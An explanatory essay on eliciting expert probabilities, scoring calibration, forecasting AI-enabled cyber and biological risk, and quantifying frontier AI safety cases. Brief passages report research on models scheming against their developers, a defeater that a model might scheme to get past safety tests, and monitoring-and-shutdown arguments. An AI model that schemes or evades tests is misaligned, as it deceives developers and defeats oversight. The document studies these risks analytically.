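The simplest procedure is to ask each expert separately and take the average or median of their estimates. This prevents the experts from influencing each other, but it also means nobody can point out that another expert has misread the question.

In a Delphi study, the experts first give estimates and written reasons on their own. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. In a variant called IDEA, the experts discuss their first estimates and then estimate again. They don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the final estimates.

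In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts write down their own judgements, discuss them with a facilitator, and then agree on one probability distribution for the group. This distribution can draw on everyone's knowledge, but the most persuasive member may have too much influence on it.

The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in 1988, combines experts' answers with a formula that gives more weight to the experts who did well on test questions. The experts don't need to agree or even talk to each other.

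### Scoring an expert on ten questions

The test questions come from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the analysts know them or will learn them later. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. A 95th percentile of 200, for example, means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is above 200.

The three percentiles define four intervals, and the analysts count how many true values fall into each. This measures calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The table shows the counts expected from a well-calibrated expert over ten questions, along with those of two invented experts.

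| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |

To get the score, the analyst compares the observed counts *n*₁ to *n*₄ with the expected counts *e*₁ to *e*₄:

*D* = 2 × [*n*₁ ln(*n*₁/*e*₁) + *n*₂ ln(*n*₂/*e*₂) + *n*₃ ln(*n*₃/*e*₃) + *n*₄ ln(*n*₄/*e*₄)].

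The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. Analysts read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is a rough approximation for ten questions. For Expert 1, *D* is about 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. This expert's ranges were too narrow. Six of the ten missed the true value, while a well-calibrated expert would miss one on average.

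An expert could avoid this by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. If the two experts in the table were equally informative and both met the cutoff, Expert 2 would get about 460 times as much weight as Expert 1.

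Ten questions give limited support for that conclusion. If two of Expert 1's six misses had fallen in the middle intervals, one on each side, the score would have been 0.10, more than fifty times its actual value. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that more test questions give better estimates of both scores, but experts have limited time to answer them.

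The test also treats the questions as independent. If one surprise, such as an unusually warm year, affects several answers, a good expert can miss all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts answering 20 related questions. At one level of dependence, 25.5% of the well-calibrated generalists scored below 0.05, compared with about 9% under a corrected score. Under either score, the model gave almost all the weight to one or two experts.

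### How many experts pass

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 that used the classical model. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, about 320 across all the studies, and each expert answered 7 to 17 test questions. The clients included the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers have also used the model for volcanic hazards on Montserrat and for aviation safety, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019).

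Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were well calibrated. In seven studies, even the best-calibrated expert had a calibration score below 0.05. The best expert's score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's, although a few answers can account for much of such a ratio.

The panels did much better than their members. When Colson and Cooke averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights, the combined distribution scored below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies.

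This result depends on how the organisers take the average. Suppose one expert is sure that a value lies between 1 and 2, and another that it lies between 9 and 10. Averaging their distributions leaves both possibilities open. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends of the ranges scored below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies.

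### The dispute over weights

In 2008 Cooke and Goossens used 45 earlier studies, with panels of 4 to 77 experts, to compare weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally. Performance weights did better, but Cooke and Goossens scored the combined estimates on the same questions they had used to set those weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that they also judged the results by the product of calibration and information, which is the formula for the performance weights.

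A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to score them. As Colson and Cooke recount, Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting experts by performance, and illustrates the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 0.5. Leaving out one tail quadruples the weight of the expert who favoured heads relative to the other. The combined probability of tails then drops to 0.32, and the analyst uses this lower figure to predict the omitted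 tail. Likewise, leaving out one head lowers the combined probability of heads to 0.32.

Colson and Cooke therefore tried every way of dividing the questions. When weights were set on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, a result this strong would happen about 1 time in 1,000.

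The advantage came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, but their calibration scores on new questions were only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, because the scores of individual experts on one panel often differ by a factor of thousands. For a rare catastrophe, the loss may still outweigh the gain, since narrower ranges are more likely to leave out the outcome that matters most.

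Performance weights also did well on a measure the model doesn't use. In an earlier analysis of 62 studies, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equal-weighted one in 74% of predictions. Performance weighting therefore seems to help for getting a single best estimate, but the case for it is weaker when the main concern is how wrong that estimate could be.

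### Turning benchmark scores into attack probabilities

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, ran an IDEA workshop on AI and cybercrime. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. They chose five, with fastest times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each, the experts assumed that it was the hardest exercise an AI model could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware. The organisers told the experts that the group's chance without AI was 25%.

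Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and seven answered all the questions. They excluded two of these for misunderstanding the question, so the results come from five people, who had 15 minutes per exercise. The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

The range at the top is wide because the two discussion groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable model. Group B thought that the exercises were tidy puzzles and that real malware work is much messier. The final estimates for the fourth exercise were 55%, 60% and 60% in Group A, and 33% and 33% in Group B.

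Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but increased it between the groups. Group A's three estimates had ranged from 40% to 60% beforehand. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. By the end, Group A expected the model to add about 33 points to the criminals' chance of success, and Group B expected it to add 8. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement and had no sign that equally qualified people might give an answer four times as large, or a quarter as large.

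Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Others were unsure what level of defence to assume, or whether the AI model could solve the exercise every time or only once. SaferAI's later procedure, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives experts more time and asks for a range as well as a best guess. This procedure is needed for the wider risk models, which can contain tens of quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI capability.

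### Biological risk and two opposite errors

Some forecasts about AI and biology can already be compared with results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either deliberately or by accident. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

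Most participants expected no model to do this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it could already do so as of April 2025, before the study came out. The experts had estimated that this ability would multiply the risk by five, so their own answers no longer supported 0.3% as the current risk.

Forecasts of a later trial erred in the other direction. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models, including some models without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

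| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial couldn't detect a small effect of AI. But so few successes would have been extremely unlikely if the true success rate with AI had been 27%. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, had the least accurate median predictions, but there were only 17 of them, so this may be partly chance.

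Forecasters underestimated how well AI models would do on a troubleshooting test and overestimated how well novices using them would do in a laboratory. A general correction, such as assuming that experts always underestimate AI, would have improved the first forecast and made the second worse. Both errors also concern the step from what a model can do on a test to what people can do with it, the same step that divided Murray and colleagues' two groups.

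The 77 forecasters disagreed far more about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200. With a spread this wide, the combined estimate depends heavily on the type of average. The arithmetic mean of 0.005% and 1% is about 0.5%, while their geometric mean is 0.07%.

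Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the estimates moved much closer together. They may have converged partly because of the new evidence and partly because forecasters didn't want to stand out, but the survey can't separate the two effects.

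### Forecasts of AI progress and catastrophe

In 2022 the institute held a larger tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

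Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The group median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual, which fits what Colson and Cooke found for equal weights. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change rule.

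The groups' estimates for human extinction and similar catastrophes still differed by roughly a factor of ten, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. AI researchers disagree among themselves too. When 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

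More recent forecasts suggest that AI progress still often comes sooner than experts predict. The institute now surveys a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

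In an earlier round, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems by 2040. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof came fourteen years before the deadline, though one success doesn't make the 60% estimate wrong.

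The wording of a question can also change what the answer means. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it could answer 23% while believing that rapid progress was very unlikely.

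### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce and slow, some researchers have asked language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi panels made up of five copies of a model, each playing a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy summarised the arguments between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first checked whether the panels could predict known success rates. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they showed the panels the results of other AI agents and asked them to estimate one that had been held back. For the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Averaging the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

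The models' uncertainty estimates were worse. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Discussion also made the panels' estimates look more certain than they should have. In a repeat of a SaferAI ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, but by only 0.5 after discussion. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. A panel of personas built on one model is therefore closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty.

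They also repeated Murray and colleagues' workshop. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from Group A's, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. The model's agreement with Group A shows that it reasons like some experts, but it is no reason to believe Group A over Group B, because nobody knows the true probability.

Agreement between language models is even less informative when they were trained on the same sources. Kauk asked 241 models the extinction question that the researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

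Test questions can at least identify weak models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of models and found them most useful when some models in the group were unreliable. Simple averages were competitive when all the models were strong. *FutureEval spring results* reports that a team of ten professional forecasters still beat the leading bots on a set of 99 ordinary forecasting questions in early 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on earlier claims that models had caught up with people, because many of those claims relied on questions that already had answers, which can leak to the models.

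### Whether calibration carries over to rare catastrophes

Supporters of the classical model have a reasonable case for trusting test questions. Experts' scores on one set of questions partly predict their performance on another, which is why performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. An expert whose 90% ranges usually miss the true value on familiar questions is probably no more careful on an unfamiliar one. Without test questions, most organisers would have to rely on reputation or on the experts' own confidence, which was a poor guide in Kirwan's study.

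The test questions in those studies were still more like each other than like a catastrophe. Accuracy can fall on unfamiliar questions, as Lorenz and Fritz's panels show. On one benchmark, the panels' largest error came when the missing agent had outperformed every agent they had seen. In estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level by 2300, the two leading models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

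In the 2022 tournament, which offers a more direct comparison, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 answered questions and their views on long-term risks. Picking the best forecasters therefore wouldn't settle the disagreement about those risks. The true long-term risks are unknown, so the better forecasters could still be closer to them on average. Parry and colleagues also found that accurate forecasters disagreed about outbreaks. Among the 15 people who had predicted the laboratory trial best, the median risk estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

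Small probabilities are also hard to test. Comparing an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles with the true values tests whether the expert can recognise a 1 in 20 chance, which is 500 times larger than 1 in 10,000. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the true probability is ten times higher. There is still a 37% chance that none of the events happens and the expert looks right. Catching an error of this size reliably would take several hundred such events, all with known outcomes and all unfamiliar to the expert.

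Test questions are therefore more useful for identifying experts whose estimates shouldn't be trusted than for confirming a very low probability. Testing part of the path to a catastrophe helps, as the laboratory trial did, but much of the estimate still depends on judgement. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, because an outbreak also depends on who would try to cause one and what would stop them, which the trial did not measure.

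## Probabilities in AI safety cases

An AI company could combine expert estimates like these into a single figure for the risk of releasing a model. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have to produce a similar estimate, but they can express it in words.

### What companies have to estimate

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the code.

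A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk before it puts a model on the market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this requirement a major advance over companies' current practice. The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Commission's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. A company that gives only a score does not have to state a probability.

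The company also decides how much risk to accept. For the main risks, it must define tiers by what the model can do, and it may also use risk estimates. It must leave a safety margin, and the European Commission tells it to consider uncertainties including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The nuclear studies provide that kind of record, although for another industry. The company then sends the EU's AI Office its estimates, its reasons for accepting the risk, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

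Companies' own safety frameworks also don't state how much risk is too much. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, found that these frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), likewise describes companies as relying on capability thresholds. It found little research that estimates the risks of frontier AI, and some existing scores come with little or no explanation of how they were calculated.

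Feakins and colleagues found that the vast majority of safety case analyses for frontier AI are qualitative. They mention one figure that resembles a failure probability. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. These rates of misbehaviour don't give the probability that a model in use will cause serious harm.

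Makers of cars and aircraft can arrive at a failure rate indirectly, by following a recognised standard and claiming the rate it associates with that level of care. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers have to work out for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### Following the pathways to harm

A company that wants a numerical estimate of its model's risk can trace how the model could lead to harm, much as reactor analysts trace an accident through an event tree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a procedure and a workbook for this.

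The assessors start from a list of the system's aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its tools and access, and look for hazards connected with each one. They then trace pathways forward from a capability to the harm it could cause, and backward from a harm to its possible causes. For each scenario they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

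SaferAI's methodology paper quotes the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can write a certain kind of malware, a 2% chance that someone will use it to do so within a year, and a 1% chance that the malware would do serious damage. The probability of the scenario is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

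Wisakanto and colleagues don't think assessors can justify figures this precise for events with no history, so they use bands that each cover about an order of magnitude. Multiplying the three factors increases the uncertainty. If each factor could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely, but even the middle 90% of products would span a factor of about 46, if the three values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their bands on a logarithmic scale. An assessor who then put the scenario in a single tenfold band would be claiming more precision than the inputs justify.

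The same researchers say they could not simply copy reactor PRA. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that its assessors never put in the event tree. The researchers' procedure makes the search for scenarios more systematic, but it can't guarantee that assessors will find them all.

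### From benchmark scores to dollars

SaferAI breaks its scenarios into smaller steps and tries to put a number on each. It first chooses representative scenarios, defined by the kind of attacker, the target and the method of attack. It then describes each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. For the chance of success, it lists the tactics an attacker needs and estimates how likely each is to work.

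They estimate all these values for a world without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. Next, they pick indicators of how much a model could help, such as its score on a hacking benchmark, and ask experts how each factor would change at a given score. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

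The invented figures below show how the factors combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The expected damage triples even though no factor rises by more than 60%. A study that measured only whether AI makes attacks more successful would miss most of the increase.

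*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. All four factors contributed, and the most important one varied by scenario.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine models. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This is partly because probabilities are capped at 100%, so a 25% chance of success can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The researchers also used language models to simulate the experts. The simulated estimates were similar for probabilities but often lower for quantities, so the resulting estimate of total risk was lower, and it was also less uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against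 using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Putting a number on the argument

Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in a safety case rather than the probability of harm. They applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to the published case that a model cannot give serious help to cyberattackers. Under this method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt some part of it, and decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. Assessors should give a number only to a case that passes the soundness check.

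Part of that case is the claim that the model creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues therefore sketched a supporting argument that the company would discover a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that the attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time.

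They calculated confidence only for the seven-day claim. That claim has three parts, each with a probability of being true given the evidence. Each part also has a side-claim, such as the claim that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. A final side-claim is that no time is lost between the steps. All the values are hypothetical.

| Claim | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
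| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No time is lost between these steps | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Assurance 2.0 has two ways to combine the values. The product method multiplies them, which gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5) and subtracts the total from 1, which gives −0.5. Barrett and colleagues round this up to zero.

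The two answers differ because they make different assumptions about dependence. Multiplying the confidences is correct only if the seven doubts are independent, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that they are, since the same team and budget might cover all three steps. Adding the doubts gives a minimum confidence that holds however the doubts are related. If the doubts overlapped as much as possible, the confidence would be 0.6, the same as for the weakest component. The same seven judgements are therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 0.6. The range shrinks when the doubts are small. With 99.3% confidence in every component, it runs from about 95% to 99.3%.

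The calculation can still help a company decide what to work on. One defeater is that real attackers have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. Another is that managers under pressure might keep the model online despite the shutdown protocol. In the example, refuting the first would raise the 0.6 to 0.85 and the overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second would raise the 0.8 to 0.9 and the overall confidence only to 0.20. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers for such comparisons because they think the absolute values mean little.

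Barrett and colleagues also needed to estimate how likely a defeater is to be right. They gave each of 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini an expert role and asked this panel about eight defeaters from the published case. The panel's probabilities were 62% to 73% for seven of them and 19% for the eighth, which was that a model would scheme to get past the tests. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points. They value this repeatability, but it is not evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

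### How doubt about the argument swamps a small probability

The formula of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright gives a worst-case failure probability of about 0.05 when there is 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0001. The next table applies the formula to other claims.

| Claimed maximum probability | Confidence in the claim | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 95% | 0.0501 |
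| 0.000001 | 95% | 0.0500 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 0.0101 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.0199 |

Making the claim a hundred times stricter hardly changes the worst case, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% cuts it by about four-fifths. A company can therefore do better with a weaker claim, since a claim of 0.01 held with 99% confidence gives a lower worst case than one of 0.0001 held with 95%. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a choice between a very strong claim that is hard to support and a weaker one that assessors can believe more firmly.

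The company could also find out what would happen if its main argument were wrong. If a separate safeguard would keep the chance of catastrophe to 10% even then, the worst case would fall from 0.05 to about 0.005. The evidence for the safeguard must not depend on the main argument, or the same mistake could invalidate both.

Risk models need this treatment too. According to SaferAI's methodology paper, experts' ranges and repeated simulation make it possible to state overall conclusions with high confidence. The simulation accounts for the experts' uncertainty about each factor, but not for the possibility that the researchers chose the wrong scenarios or factors. An assessor who gives that possibility a 5% chance still has a worst case of about 0.05.

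### The case for numbers

Supporters of numerical risk estimates assume that a decision about risk needs a limit on risk. Capability thresholds can trigger safeguards, but Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds don't show how much the safeguards reduce the danger or whether they are enough. The US aviation regulator sets a numerical limit, requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

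Such a limit is only as useful as the estimates people compare with it. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.1 for the easiest event in the US simulator study, all the teams might have passed. But their estimates spanned three orders of magnitude, so with a limit somewhere in the middle of that range, the result would have depended on which team the plant hired.

Numbers also let decision-makers compare AI risks with each other and with better-understood risks. Ziosi and colleagues accept that scores are easier to compare and add up, but they warn that comparisons between different kinds of risk can mislead. A dollar figure measures the harm from ransomware reasonably well, but a company that ranked its risks by dollars might neglect discrimination and human rights violations, which dollars measure much less well.

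Another premise is that people can check a number against what happens and correct it. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some kind of cyberattack by ten, and annual damage doesn't rise, the researchers know they have to review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument is good when applied to common harms such as fraud, though few data so far link actual harm directly to AI. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because a company could overstate or understate a 1 in 10,000 annual risk by a factor of ten and would probably still see no catastrophe in a decade.

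Giving numbers can reveal disagreement even when nobody can check them against events. In SaferAI's earlier workshop on malware, both groups could have agreed that AI would help criminals "somewhat", but one group expected about four times as much help as the other, and the reasons they gave explained the difference. The word "unacceptable" in the cyber safety case can also hide disagreement. Barrett and colleagues suggest defining it as more than a stated probability of losing more than a stated sum or number of lives. Two executives who both accept the original claim may then find that they had very different limits in mind.

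### The case against numbers

The most basic objection is that nobody can list all the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast AI with medicine. Regulators who worry that a new drug will damage the liver already know what liver damage is and how to detect it, so the main question is how often it will happen. Frontier AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. An analyst can't assign a probability to an event that is missing from the list, and people tend to assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen.

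Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem in the cyber case. The company can't test for unknown kinds of attack, so it relies on monitoring. If the monitoring might be too slow, Assurance 2.0 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk, which means estimating the damage from attacks nobody can describe.

Carpenter and colleagues think analysts should produce estimates anyway. They base their proposal on an exercise in which the US government gives insurers detailed descriptions of imaginary terrorist attacks and asks them to estimate their losses. In one, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. For AI, they propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group, experienced in insurance, estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine and publish the results, and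 the process would start again with a new account. Over time, the list would include more of the events that nobody had imagined before.

The government asked the insurers in the Atlanta exercise to estimate only the losses from the attack, which is easier than estimating its probability. The chance of a bomb at that corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is close to zero, so anyone estimating the probability has to decide which other attacks the scenario represents. SaferAI's researchers make a similar decision whenever they call a scenario representative. The length of the list of scenarios also does not show how much is missing from it. If the individual estimates are right, their total is a minimum for the overall risk, and a company that presents it as the whole risk is assuming that the list is complete.

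Critics also object to the rules for combining numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that such methods sometimes give implausible results. Proponents of the methods usually demonstrate them on examples and seldom test them in experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that they need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

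The product method, which multiplies the confidence in each component of an argument, can give a higher score to a less complete safety case. If a company sets out seven components and an assessor is 95% confident in each, the overall confidence is 0.70. If a second company makes the same argument but leaves three of the components unstated, its confidence is 0.81, although its safety case is worse. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to reward a more thorough argument, but the number then depends on how generous the assessor is.

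Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to escape the 2017 criticism because assessors check the argument before calculating, and because the calculation is cautious. These are reasonable defences against overconfidence, but they do less to make the figure informative, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors should use it mainly for less critical systems. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety case practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

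Multiplying probability by severity can also fail to distinguish between very different risks. Feakins and colleagues note that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it seems to make the risk infinite. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction would then look as dangerous as one with a 1 in a billion chance. They point to the British rule that a company must reduce a risk until further reduction would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A limit on the probability alone would also avoid the problem.

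Finally, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score compresses uncertainty and can give a false sense of precision. But a company that enters "unlikely" in a matrix also reduces a wide range of possibilities to one box, and readers can't tell how wide the range was. The objection is mainly a reason to publish ranges and assumptions with any estimate.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will work for frontier AI, but they are more concerned about what developers do before calculating a number. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers controlled its hazards throughout its design, and tests are only one part of that work. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model does anything dangerous in tests. A numerical estimate attached to such a case would have the same gap. A company that did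 the hazard analysis properly might still want a number, and it would have a better list of pathways to work from.

### Would separate teams get the same number?

Barrett and colleagues ran one procedure ten times, with the same people and the same language model, to test whether it gives stable answers. Murray and colleagues came closer to testing agreement by comparing nine experts with each other and with the simulated experts. But everyone in that comparison worked with a single risk model that SaferAI had already built, so they all had the same scenario, four factors, attack steps and benchmarks.

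This resembles the last phase at Ispra, when the teams no longer had to define the failure event or divide up the task, but their results still differed considerably. An AI safety team has to make those decisions too. Teams might disagree about whether to count only attacks that cause more than $1 billion of damage, or also smaller attacks that add up to as much. They might also disagree about whether to treat a company's monitoring and shutdown procedures as separate safeguards, or to expect the same management failure to defeat both.

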